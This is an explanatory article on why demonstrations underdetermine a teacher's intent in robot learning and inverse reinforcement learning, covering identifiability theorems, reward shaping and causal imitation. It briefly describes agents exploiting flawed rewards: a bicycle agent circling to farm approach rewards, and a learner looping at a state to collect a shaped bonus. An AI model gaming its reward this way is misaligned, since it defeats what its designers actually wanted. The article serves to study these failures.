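# Why demonstrations underdetermine intent: evidence from robot teaching and AI training

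## What a demonstration shows and what it leaves open

In learning from demonstration, a person teaches a machine a new skill by performing the task or steering the machine through it, instead of writing a program. Calinon (2019), in *Learning from Demonstration (Programming by Demonstration)*, uses the two names in the title as synonyms and says the aim is to open programming to novices, who already teach one another skills this way. A demonstration is a recorded example of somebody doing a task, given to a learner to learn from. The recording can contain camera images, joint angles, mouse clicks or written answers, and the learner can be a robot arm, an office program or a language model.

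Engineers use demonstrations because the alternatives have drawbacks. Specifying the right action for every possible state is laborious and sometimes impossible. Setting a numerical goal requires translating preferences into a formula, and a machine that optimises the formula may exploit any mistake in it. Letting the machine experiment freely can be expensive or dangerous. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes these drawbacks and notes that an expert can sometimes show a behaviour more easily than anyone can specify it.

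A recording also captures details that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose a teacher shows a robot how to wipe crumbs off a table, using a yellow cloth, starting at the window end and wiping with the left hand. The teacher's *intent* is what the teacher wants achieved, including how it should carry over to situations the teacher never showed, such as other tables or rooms. An *incidental feature* is a feature of the demonstration or its setting that plays no part in the intent. The cloth's color is presumably incidental, but nothing in the recording indicates that removing the crumbs matters and the color doesn't. Demonstrations *underdetermine* the intent when several intents fit them equally well.

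*Rational Inverse Reasoning (2025)*, a paper on imitation from a few examples, includes a questionnaire for people that opens with a short video. In it, a cursor moves a blue box out of the top-right corner and puts a red circle there. The instructions list three explanations that all fit the video perfectly: the task was to move the red circle to the corner, to move red objects there, or to move circles there.

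### Three families of learner

The simplest learner records and replays. An operator moves a robot through a series of positions, the controller stores them, and the robot runs through them again. A macro recorder in an office program does the same with keystrokes and clicks. Replay works as long as the next part or document is exactly where the last one was.

Behavioural cloning goes further by training a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The engineer collects pairs of observations and actions from the teacher, chooses a model (now usually a neural network) and a measure of the gap between its predicted actions and the teacher's, and adjusts the model until the gap is small. This is ordinary supervised learning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning (2025)* states the underlying assumption that the expert acts optimally and the demonstration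 data are sufficient to infer the correct action in any given state. On that assumption, everything the teacher did was right, including habits and accidents. If the teacher always swings the arm wide to avoid a lamp, a policy that takes the direct route is scored as wrong, whether or not the lamp will be there next time.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring the goal behind observed behaviour. It represents the goal as a *reward function*, which gives situations or actions a numerical score for how desirable they are. The learner searches for a reward function that would explain the behaviour, then works out a policy that scores well on it. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference from cloning with a robot that has to cross a city quickly, given some routes driven by an expert. Cloning might produce the rule "turn right at this intersection", which doesn't help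 at an intersection the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning might produce a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which also applies to new streets.

This is a real gain, but it shifts the ambiguity to the choice of reward function. It has been proved that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. In the city example, somebody also had to supply speed limits and stop signs as candidate features. If the fast roads are also the wide ones, the expert's routes fit "prefer wide roads" as well as they fit "prefer fast roads".

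Whether this ambiguity matters in practice depends on *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the learner meets in use. Almost by definition, two intents that fit the demonstrations equally well imply the same behaviour in the demonstrated situations, so they can lead to different behaviour only in other situations. A robot that has learned "pick up the yellow cloth" will look competent until it needs to pick up a blue one.

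Some of the shift comes from the learner itself. *Physical AI (2026)*, a survey, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which leads to a view that no demonstration contained. The policy then has no good guide to the next action, so low error on the training data does not guarantee success at the task. Gammelli and colleagues describe the textbook remedy, DAgger. The robot runs its current policy, an expert supplies the right action for each state the robot reached, and the engineer retrains the policy on the enlarged data. This addresses drift but may not resolve underdetermination, because in a house with only yellow cloths the expert's corrections will be about yellow cloths too.

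### The green ball

*On Ambiguity in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, by Bensch and Hellström, illustrates the problem with a simple example. A room contains balls and cubes, each of them red, blue or green, and the robot's camera can distinguish the shapes and colours. A teacher who wants the robot to collect the balls steers it by remote control to a green ball and closes the gripper. From this demonstration, the robot has to work out what to do next.

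One can write an intent as the set of kinds of object that the robot should grip. Two shapes and three colours make six kinds. Each kind is either in the set or out of it, which gives 2⁶ = 64 sets, and dropping the empty one leaves 63 possible intents. Some are natural ("any ball") and some are odd ("a blue cube or a red ball"). The count grows quickly as attributes are added. A third attribute with four values, such as size, makes 24 kinds of object and 2²⁴ − 1 = 16,777,215 intents. Bensch and Hellström also add a fourth attribute with six values, which makes 144 kinds and roughly 10⁴³ intents.

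A demonstration rules out every intent that leaves out the demonstrated object, so demonstrating the green ball rules out 31 of the 63 intents and leaves 32. Exactly half of those include the red ball and half include the blue cube, so the learner still can't predict whether the teacher means to include either one. Each further kind of object the teacher demonstrates halves the list again, but the learner remains at fifty-fifty on every kind it hasn't yet seen. A learner that is open to every possible intent therefore can't generalise, which Bensch and Hellström liken to rote learning.

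So the designer has to rule some intents out in advance. A natural restriction is to allow only intents that, for each attribute, either name one value or ignore the attribute. Shape can then be ball, cube or "whatever", and colour can be red, blue, green or "whatever", for 3 × 4 = 12 intents. This has a price, since "a blue or green ball" is no longer on the list and the robot could never learn it. But now one demonstration does a lot of work. The green ball deletes eight intents and leaves four:

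- grip a green ball
- grip any ball
- grip any green object
- grip any object

Next the teacher grips a red ball. This rules out "green ball" and "any green object", leaving two possible intents, "any ball" and "any object". Gripping a blue ball rules out neither. Even a thousand balls would not rule out "any object", because every ball is an object.

Demonstrations of wanted behaviour rule out only the intents that are too narrow to include them, so broader intents always remain. A teacher who wants the robot to grip any object can show this with a green ball and a red cube, but a teacher who wants it to grip only green balls will always leave at least four possible intents, however many green balls the demonstrations include. Bensch and Hellström give the example of a robot that distinguishes 100 colours, where no demonstration of gripping green balls can rule out intents that include the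 other 99. Ruling those out takes something else, such as feedback on the robot's own attempts or a spoken instruction, both of which they leave to future work.

If an intent can only name an attribute's value or ignore the attribute, each added attribute doubles the number of intents that survive the first demonstration, because that attribute might or might not be incidental. Two attributes leave four intents, and four leave 16. Twenty attributes, far fewer than a camera image has, leave more than a million.

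Bensch and Hellström include one setup in which a single demonstration removes all ambiguity. Every intent in that setup must specify a value for every attribute, so the only intent that fits the demonstration is to repeat it exactly. This is record and replay, expressed in terms of sets. It removes the ambiguity only because the designer assumed beforehand that every detail of a demonstration is intended, which is false for the teacher in this room.

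### Putting weights on the survivors

Counting gives equal weight to all four intents that still fit the green ball demonstration. A learner could instead use Bayes' rule to give each intent a probability proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of seeing this demonstration if that intent were the true one.

We can calculate a weight for each intent if we assume that all the intents have equal priors and that the teacher picks each example at random from the kinds of object the intent covers. The chance of seeing a green ball is then 1 if the intent is "green ball", 1/2 if it is "any green object", 1/3 if it is "any ball", and 1/6 if it is "any object". These chances add up to 2, so halving each one gives that intent's weight after one green ball. For several demonstrations, the learner multiplies together the chances under each intent, then rescales the products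 so they add up to 1.

| Intent | Kinds covered | After one green ball | After three green balls | After a green, a red and a blue ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green ball | 1 | 1/2 | 6/7 | 0 |
| Any ball | 3 | 1/6 | 2/63 | 8/9 |
| Any green object | 2 | 1/4 | 3/28 | 0 |
| Any object | 6 | 1/12 | 1/252 | 1/9 |

After one green ball, the learner favours copying the colour. It assigns only a 1/4 probability to the teacher wanting a red ball gripped (1/6 from "any ball" plus 1/12 from "any object"), although this teacher would want that. After a green, a red and a blue ball, "any ball" is 8 times as probable as "any object", and each further ball doubles that ratio. Simple elimination could never separate these two hypotheses, because both are consistent with every ball shown.

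This result depends on the assumption that the teacher picks at random from the objects that fit the intent. Navarro, Dry and Lee call this strong sampling in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*. They contrast it with weak sampling, under which an example that fits two hypotheses doesn't change their relative odds. With weak sampling and equal priors, the four intents each have probability 1/4 after the green ball, and "any ball" and "any object" remain equally likely however many balls the teacher picks. With strong sampling, the absence of cubes is evidence for "any ball" over "any object". That inference is sound if the teacher could easily have picked a cube and would have done so had cubes counted, but it is worthless if the cubes were in a cupboard.

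The column for three green balls shows what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose the teacher wants any ball but uses green ones because a box of them is at hand. After three honest demonstrations, the learner assigns 86% probability to "green ball" and about 3% to "any ball", and each further green ball makes it more confident in the wrong answer.

Navarro and colleagues think few if any real situations are simple enough for strong sampling to be right, because real examples tend to come in clumps, such as the same object twice or several objects from the same place. They propose a mixture in which each example has some probability of being a proper random pick and otherwise doesn't help distinguish between the hypotheses that fit it. Setting that probability to one half in the green-ball room weakens the preferences between hypotheses without reversing them. After three differently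 coloured balls, the odds of "any ball" over "any object" drop from 8:1 to about 3.4:1, and after three green balls, "green ball" still has a probability of 78%.

Priors could help the learner reach the right interpretation, "any ball", up to a point. Under strong sampling, one green ball favours "green ball" over "any ball" by 3 to 1, so a learner that initially thought "any ball" more than three times as plausible would still prefer it. After three green balls, the initial odds for "any ball" would have to be more than 27 to 1. A general preference for simplicity would eliminate long lists such as "a red, green, blue or purple ball", as Bensch and Hellström suggest, but the simplest of the four remaining descriptions is arguably "any object", which is too broad rather than too narrow.

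### Why better sensing would not help

Robot teachers face other difficulties, several of which are also called ambiguity. A camera with poor colour vision may confuse green with blue. Something may block one party's view of the table, so that two demonstrations that differ for the teacher look identical to the robot. The teacher may fumble, or do the task differently each time. A human hand can also make movements that a two-fingered gripper can't, so some demonstrated actions have no direct equivalent for the robot. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) repeats an earlier survey's list of teaching problems, which separates ambiguous demonstrations from unsuccessful ones and from states that nobody demonstrated.

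The demonstration in the green-ball room fits four intents, even though the camera identifies the object correctly and the grip succeeds. The teacher steers the robot's own gripper, so no movement has to be translated from the teacher's body to the robot's. Nor can a single demonstration be inconsistent with itself. Bensch and Hellström remark that even a human onlooker with superior perception could not be certain of the teacher's intention.

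Better sensing can even make a demonstration more ambiguous. If the robot had no colour vision, it could not represent "green ball" or "any green object", and two possible intents would remain instead of four. Bensch and Hellström suspect that the issue had received so little attention because designers usually tailor the sensors to one task, which also determines which features count. A robot meant to learn many different tasks needs many sensors, and most of what they detect will be irrelevant to any given task.

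The usual advice for inconsistent demonstrations is to collect several and keep what they have in common. This removes unwanted features that vary, such as the shaking of a teacher's hand, but keeps those that don't. If the ball is green in all of a hundred flawless demonstrations, the method keeps its color as part of the task.

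## Mathematical results on recovering a goal from behaviour

The learner in the green-ball room could check each possible intent because someone had listed them. There are infinitely many possible reward functions, but mathematicians have worked out how far demonstrations can narrow them down. Many reward functions still fit the demonstrations even when the learner has every advantage, including unlimited demonstrations, full knowledge of how the world responds to each action, and a teacher who chooses actions by a known rule.

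Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of recovering a goal from behaviour to 1964, when Kalman asked whether an observer of optimal control could recover the coefficients of the cost function it minimises. Economists took up the problem in the 1970s for a practical reason. A pattern in people's behaviour may vanish once a government changes the rules, so a forecaster needs to know what people want as well as what they have done.

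Nearly all the results model the world as a *Markov decision process*. The world is always in one of several states. An agent picks an action, the world moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent collects a reward. Later rewards count for less. With a *discount factor* of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives one step later and as 0.81 if two steps later. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected discounted total from any starting state.

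### A reward of zero explains any behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) asks which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because every policy, including the teacher's, then earns the same total. The Gradient's introduction to the subject, *Learning from humans*, describes solutions like this as silly, but no demonstration can rule this one out.

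For a world with finitely many states, and a reward that depends only on the state, Ng and Russell described the whole set of solutions. Number the actions so that the teacher always takes action 1. Let R be the list of rewards, one per state, let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under action 1, and let Pₐ be the same table under some other action a. The teacher's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a, all entries of the following list are zero or more:

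(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R

The part (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the discounted total reward the teacher can expect from each state. So the condition requires the teacher's action to lead, on average, to next states worth at least as much as those any other action leads to. Setting R to zero satisfies it with equality. Doubling a solution gives another solution, so if there is one nonzero solution, there are infinitely many. Adding two solutions also gives a solution.

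Ng and Russell call this degeneracy a key issue and suggest rules for choosing among the candidate rewards. The learner should prefer a reward that makes the teacher's action better than the next-best action by a wide margin, within a cap on the size of the rewards. It should also prefer small rewards, which tends to leave most states with zero reward. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can then efficiently find the reward that best satisfies these rules. The rules are sensible, but they reflect the designer's taste, and the demonstrations contain no evidence for them.

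### Potential shaping

The zero reward is easy to spot and discard. A more troublesome family of rewards comes from work on adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides quote Randløv and Alstrøm's account of how this went wrong when they trained an agent to drive a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away, so it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

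Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Assign each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add this to its reward:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential now earns a bonus, and moving back incurs a penalty of about the same size, so driving in circles gains nothing. Adding such a term never changes which policies are optimal, because the discounted bonuses along any path from a starting state s₀ mostly cancel. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the next contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀) and a term at the far end that shrinks to zero. Every path from the same start therefore gets the same adjustment, and the ranking of the paths doesn't change.

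This result helps engineers who want to speed up learning, but it is a problem for anyone trying to infer a goal from behaviour, because the potentials are arbitrary. Whatever the teacher's true reward, a family of other rewards, defined by one freely chosen number for each state, would make exactly the same behaviour optimal. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the best policy either. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of change to the reward may make a poor policy look optimal unless one assumes more about the world. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens that converse and develops an analogy with physics, in which shaping behaves like the gradient of a potential.

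### An example with two states and a goal

An example world has two states, A and B, and a goal that the agent can't leave. The agent can *go*, which moves it from A to B or from B to the goal, or *wait*, which keeps it where it is. The only reward is 1 for going from B to the goal, and the discount factor is 0.9.

Suppose B now has a potential of 5 and the other two states have 0. The reward for going at A is then 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. The reward for going at B is 1 + 0 − 5 = −4, and the reward for waiting at B is 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5.

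| State and action | Leads to | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go at A | B | 0 | 4.5 |
| Wait at A | A | 0 | 0 |
| Go at B | Goal | 1 | −4 |
| Wait at B | B | 0 | −0.5 |

Going to the goal is still the best option for an agent at B, even though the shaped reward for reaching it is −4. Going immediately gives a discounted total of −4, waiting one step first gives −0.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −4.1, and waiting forever gives −5. From A, going straight to the goal gives 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 and waiting one step first gives 0.81, the same totals as under the original reward. A teacher who always goes straight to the goal is therefore behaving optimally under either reward, so no number of demonstrations in this world can distinguish the two.

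Now suppose the transitions change so that going at A leads back to A and waiting at A leads to B. The learner knows about the change and plans perfectly, but keeps the reward it inferred for each state-action pair. If it inferred the teacher's original reward, it waits at A, goes at B and reaches the goal, for a total of 0.9. If it inferred the shaped reward, it gets 4.5 each time it goes at A, so it keeps doing that forever. This loop earns nothing under the original reward but totals 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 under the shaped one, where heading for the goal would total −3.6.

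The learner's perfect fit to the demonstrations didn't protect it, because they only tested the rewards at A and B together. In the original world, an agent that receives 4.5 at A receives a penalty of 5 at B one step later, which after discounting cancels the 4.5 exactly. No demonstration contained the reward without the penalty, so a reward of any size at A, with a matching penalty at B, would have fitted equally well. The rewiring separates them, and the learner can now collect the reward at A at every step without going to B. A behavioural-cloning policy would also get stuck at A, since it has learned to choose "go" there. Inferred goals can carry over to new situations, but this is an advantage only if the learner has inferred the right goal.

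The shaping formula assigns a bonus to a move between two states, but the learner in this example attached the bonus to an action. If it had stored "4.5 for moving from A to B" instead of "4.5 for going at A", waiting at A would now earn the bonus, and the learner would reach the goal. But the demonstrations don't favour either version, because going at A and moving from A to B always happened together in the original world.

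A preference for small rewards would not have helped the learner either, if we apply Ng and Russell's idea to rewards for each state and action. That preference does reject the shaped reward above, whose absolute values sum to 9, against 1 for the original. But shaping the original with potentials of 0.9 at A and 1 at B produces a reward of 0 for going, −0.09 for waiting at A and −0.1 for waiting at B. Going still beats waiting by the same margins, and the absolute values sum to only 0.19, so the preference selects this reward over the original. In the rewired world, a learner with this reward also loops at A forever, because going from A gives 0 and waiting gives −0.09.

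### What a noisy teacher reveals

A teacher who always takes the best action shows which action is best, but not how much better it is than the alternatives. A teacher who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more, provided that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones.

The standard way to model this is *entropy regularisation*. The teacher maximises the reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable, weighted by a number λ. The teacher then takes every action with a nonzero probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the expected total of reward and future bonuses from taking that action. If λ is 1 and the teacher goes 90% of the time and waits 10%, then going must be worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more than waiting.

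Cao and colleagues assume that the learner knows these probabilities exactly, along with λ, the discount factor and the transition probabilities. They then give the complete set of rewards that fit. Pick any number v(s) for each state. There is exactly one reward function for which the teacher's policy is optimal and v(s) is the total that the teacher can expect from state s:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

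Every reward that fits has this form. Here π(a|s) is the probability that the teacher takes action a in state s, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that the world then moves to s′, and the sum runs over all next states.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The teacher's action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so they supply only n × (k − 1) independent facts, which leaves n numbers undetermined. In the world with A, B and a goal, the reward has six numbers. The teacher's behaviour settles three, and the learner needs other information to determine the rest.

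If λ = 1 and a teacher goes 90% of the time at both A and B, setting v to zero everywhere gives a reward of −0.11 for going and −2.30 for waiting, in either state. Changing only v(B), to −5, gives 4.39 for going at A, −2.30 for waiting there, −5.11 for going at B and −2.80 for waiting there. Both rewards produce the same 90–10 behaviour. Subtracting one from the other cancels the logarithms and leaves a shaping term averaged over possible next states. For this kind of teacher, in a fixed world, rewards that produce the same behaviour therefore differ only by shaping.

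Choosing v = 0 makes the reward for an action depend only on how often the teacher took it, so the learner treats everything the teacher usually did as valuable for its own sake. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly make this kind of choice, which amounts to assuming that the teacher considers only the present step.

Later papers build on this result. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the same formula and uses least squares to select one representative from the set. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the characterisation from small tables of states and actions to general spaces, including continuous ones.

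Extra assumptions shrink the set of possible rewards. One such assumption is that the teacher's reward depends only on the state, not on the action. This rules out most shaping terms, because they give different rewards for actions that lead to different states. Call two states linked if some state, possibly one of the two, can lead to either of them in one step. Cao and colleagues prove that, in a world without chance, a state-only reward can be recovered up to an added constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states. The small world above meets this condition, since A can lead to A or B, and B can lead to B or the goal. Its reward isn't state-only, though, because at B it rewards going but not waiting. A learner that assumes state-only rewards can't represent a teacher who cares about how the robot does something as well as where things end up.

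A known deadline can also help to recover the reward. The teacher's choices shift as the end approaches, and if the reward stays the same throughout, these shifts help to separate what the teacher wants now from what the teacher wants later. This fails in a world that strictly alternates between two groups of states, because adding an amount to the rewards in one group and subtracting a slightly larger amount from those in the other doesn't affect any decision. Demonstrations from two teachers who share a reward but face sufficiently different worlds can also determine that reward up to a constant. However, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no number of teachers is enough when some variable, such as the weather, evolves regardless of what anyone does.

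These theorems assume that the learner has watched the teacher many times in every state. In a house with only yellow cloths, no demonstration includes a blue one, so the teacher's behaviour with a blue cloth is unknown and can't constrain the reward. The robot in that house therefore has less information about the goal than the theorems assume.

### When ambiguity is harmless

A learner's inability to identify the reward exactly is sometimes harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a criterion for when it is. Let f(R) be the data that a teacher with reward R would produce, in unlimited quantity, and let g(R) be whatever the engineer wants to compute from the reward. If the true reward is R\*, a reasonable learner may end up with any reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R\*). The ambiguity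 is harmless if every such R′ also gives g(R′) = g(R\*).

In the small world, f(R) is the optimal policy before the rewiring. If the engineer wants an optimal policy for that same world, all the surviving rewards are equally good. They are not all equally good for the rewired world, as the loop at A shows. The ambiguity would also be harmful if the engineer wanted to know how much the teacher would value being moved from A to B, since the original reward puts B ahead of A by 0.1 and the shaped one puts it behind by 4.9. So whether a set of demonstrations is good enough depends partly on what the engineer wants to use the recovered reward for.

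The same test can be used to compare different kinds of data. Skalse and colleagues illustrate it with the case of a person who ranks whole courses of behaviour instead of performing one. With unlimited comparisons, the learner recovers the true ordering of all possible courses of behaviour, which is enough to compute an optimal policy in the given world. Skalse and colleagues also show that if an intermediate quantity is too ambiguous for a purpose, everything computed from it is too ambiguous as well, so a better algorithm at a later stage can't fix the problem.

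Researchers commonly respond to ambiguity by adding assumptions until only one reward fits. Skalse and colleagues instead describe the ambiguity that remains under various assumptions, so that practitioners can compare it with what their application can tolerate. This seems safer, because a learner with a false assumption can arrive at a single reward that is wrong.

### Telling a teacher's goals from a teacher's errors

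Cao and colleagues give the learner an exact model of how the teacher turns a reward into actions. Nobody has an exact model of how human teachers do this. People forget things, plan only a few steps ahead and hold false beliefs, and many of their errors are systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner can infer when the teacher's degree of rationality is unknown.

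They split the teacher into a reward and a *planner*, which turns that reward into behaviour and contains all the teacher's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the behaviour. A planner and reward are compatible with the behaviour if the planner, applied to the reward, produces it. Their first theorem is that any reward is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the behaviour. If any planner is allowed, the teacher who starts wiping at the window end may want the crumbs to end up on the far side, or may just have a habit that wastes time.

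The *regret* of a policy is how far it falls short of the best policy for a given reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a machine does without knowing the teacher's reward, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half the worst possible. Watching the teacher in more worlds doesn't necessarily help, because in their setup the learner already knows what the teacher would do in every situation.

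Results like this usually go away once we prefer simple explanations to complicated ones, and most of the paper is about why that fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, the so-called Kolmogorov complexity. Then they construct three explanations that are obviously wrong and very short. Applied to the teacher who always goes, they are:

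- The teacher wants nothing, and has a planner that outputs "go" whatever the reward.
- The teacher gets a reward of 1 for each action that the teacher in fact takes and 0 for any other, and greedily picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The teacher loses 1 for each action that the teacher in fact takes, and greedily picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour, so any explanation, sensible or not, must contain a program for that behaviour. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest such program. Each of these three explanations is that program plus a few extra lines, so each is close to the minimum length.

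A fourth explanation is arguably the most worrying. It takes the sensible explanation, whatever that is, and reverses the signs of both planner and reward. The teacher then hates reaching the goal, but is so mistaken about how to avoid it that the behaviour is the same. The reversal adds little more than a couple of minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a teacher's goals from their exact opposite. A machine that tried to help with the reversed goals would work against the teacher at every step.

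The claims about the short explanations are proved for any programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones, but they offer only arguments for this and label it a conjecture. One argument comes from a study of anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of a person has to include the size of that effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that people disagree, both between and within cultures, about which behaviour is rational.

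The main conclusion doesn't really depend on the conjecture. If the sensible explanation were as short as the degenerate ones, they would tie on simplicity, and the teacher's goal would still be unidentified. The vagueness of "close to the minimum" is a more serious weakness. Under the usual prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, so a gap of ten bits makes a difference of about 1,000 to 1, and the choice of programming language can shift the gap by that much or more. Somebody could pick a language in which sensible accounts of people come out short, but that choice would build in an assumption about people rather than apply a general preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann also tried counting a program's running time as well as its length, and the problem remained.

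### Replies that make assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely work out what others want and often agree about it. They conclude that people must share beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these beliefs, which they call normative assumptions, don't come from observing behaviour alone. They think a machine also needs some of these assumptions, and they hope that a small number will be enough, with data supplying the rest.

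Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways researchers have modelled a teacher's planner, the process that turns preferences into actions. One is to add detail to the model by hand. Evans and colleagues, for example, model people who plan too few steps ahead or overvalue immediate rewards, and infer the bias and the preferences together. The other is to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a promising attempt that starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic errors.

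Even the weak assumption that teachers succeed at a task more often than they fail rules out the reversed explanation, which requires the teacher to fail every time. Assuming that the teacher looks more than one step ahead rules out the two greedy explanations. But these assumptions don't resolve the question of the window end, because a teacher who is competent overall can still have a pointless habit. The learner needs fairly detailed knowledge of how people wipe tables to recognise that habit. For incidental features, then, the success of the reply depends on how detailed the model of the teacher is.

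A learner could also look at how the teacher reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, which only four tens can beat. Bob has been playing confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the odds that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that his hand is better. The two rewards are opposites, yet in both cases she acts rationally given her estimate of his hand. If we could see that her decision procedure uses the cards, we would conclude that she wants the money. But we would first have to know which part of the procedure represents the cards, which is itself a hard problem for a human brain.

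AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains Skalse and Abate's work on how accurate the learner's model of the teacher has to be. The learner assumes that the teacher turns rewards into behaviour by one rule, but the teacher actually uses another. Skalse and Abate try to find exactly which differences between the two rules still leave the inferred reward close enough to the true one.

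Small errors in a learner's assumptions about its teacher can matter. Suppose a teacher takes one sweet now instead of waiting two steps for a larger handful. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that the handful is worth at most 1 / 0.81, or about 1.23 sweets, to the teacher. If the teacher's discount factor is actually 0.5, the handful could be worth as much as 4. The learner has mistaken the teacher's impatience for a lack of interest in the handful, and seeing the same choice again would only reinforce the mistake.

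### When the teacher sees more than the learner

So far the learner has seen everything the teacher acted on. Suppose instead that a worker sorts boxes into two bins by a label on the underside, which the robot's camera can't see, and half of the boxes go into each bin. A robot that reproduces those proportions matches the worker's recorded behaviour exactly, but still puts half of the boxes in the wrong bin. No reward function would fix this, because the robot lacks information about the boxes, not about the goal.

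Hidden causes can also make a visible feature misleading. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) give the example of an ant-shaped robot in a maze. The expert senses which way its body points. The imitator doesn't, but it has a compass whose reading depends on both the body's direction and a hidden wind. The wind also affects how hard the goal is to reach, but the compass affects nothing. In the demonstrations, the compass tends to point east when the expert turns right, because an eastward gust causes both. An imitator that learns this pattern will turn into walls when the wind changes.

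For such cases, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020) and later authors use causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to their effects, to work out which visible variables an imitator can safely rely on. Tagor and colleagues use a version called the *sequential π-backdoor criterion*, which requires a set of variables that blocks every non-causal route between an action and the final outcome. If the imitator bases its actions on such a set, the hidden causes no longer distort what it learns. In the maze, the set includes position, joint angles and velocities but excludes the compass, so the learner does better if it ignores the compass, even though it can see it.

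Tagor and colleagues also tested this in simulated tasks they designed to contain such hidden influences. Ordinary behavioural cloning, which used all the visible variables, reached 5.6% of the expert's success rate on average. Cloning restricted to the variables that the criterion allows reached 73.8%, and their two methods that combine this restriction with reinforcement learning reached about 90%. Using the right variables was not enough on its own. Restricted cloning fell from 88.9% in a medium-sized ant maze to 71.2% in a large one, and to 30.8% with a humanoid robot, because small errors accumulated over longer routes.

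These figures measure the effect of a trap whose location the experimenters knew. In general, the criterion requires a correct diagram, which demonstrations alone don't provide. In the yellow cloth example, someone would have to tell the learner that the diagram has no arrow from the cloth's colour to the teacher's movements.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, treat two kinds of hidden cause in one framework. The first kind, like the label under the box, is visible only to the expert. The second is noise that neither the expert nor the imitator can see, such as a gust that disturbs both a drone's position and the pilot's hand on the stick. Shao and colleagues use the earlier part of each recording as an *instrument*, a statistical term for a quantity that influences what the learner observes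 but is unrelated to the present noise. Any variation that traces back to the instrument therefore reflects how the expert really responds. They prove an upper bound on how far the imitator can fall short of the expert, and their algorithm, DML-IL, outperformed earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks. The method requires the past to be unrelated to the present noise, a condition that would presumably fail for a wind that blows steadily all day.

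None of these theorems shows how often learners pick a reward that later fails. Cao and colleagues' formula gives every reward that a learner could settle on, but the one it settles on depends on the algorithm, the starting values, the tie-breaking rule and the data it gets. The loop at A required a particular reward and a particular rewiring, and a real robot might never encounter that combination or might encounter it on its first day in a new building. Finding out how often such failures happen requires studying actual machines in the places where people use them.

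## Experience with factory robots and office software taught by example

Factories have taught robots by demonstration for decades, usually by record and replay. A technician uses a *teach pendant*, a handheld control box with buttons or a small joystick, to move the arm to a position, records that position, and goes on to the next. On many newer arms, including *collaborative* ones built to work beside people, the technician can instead move the arm into place by hand.

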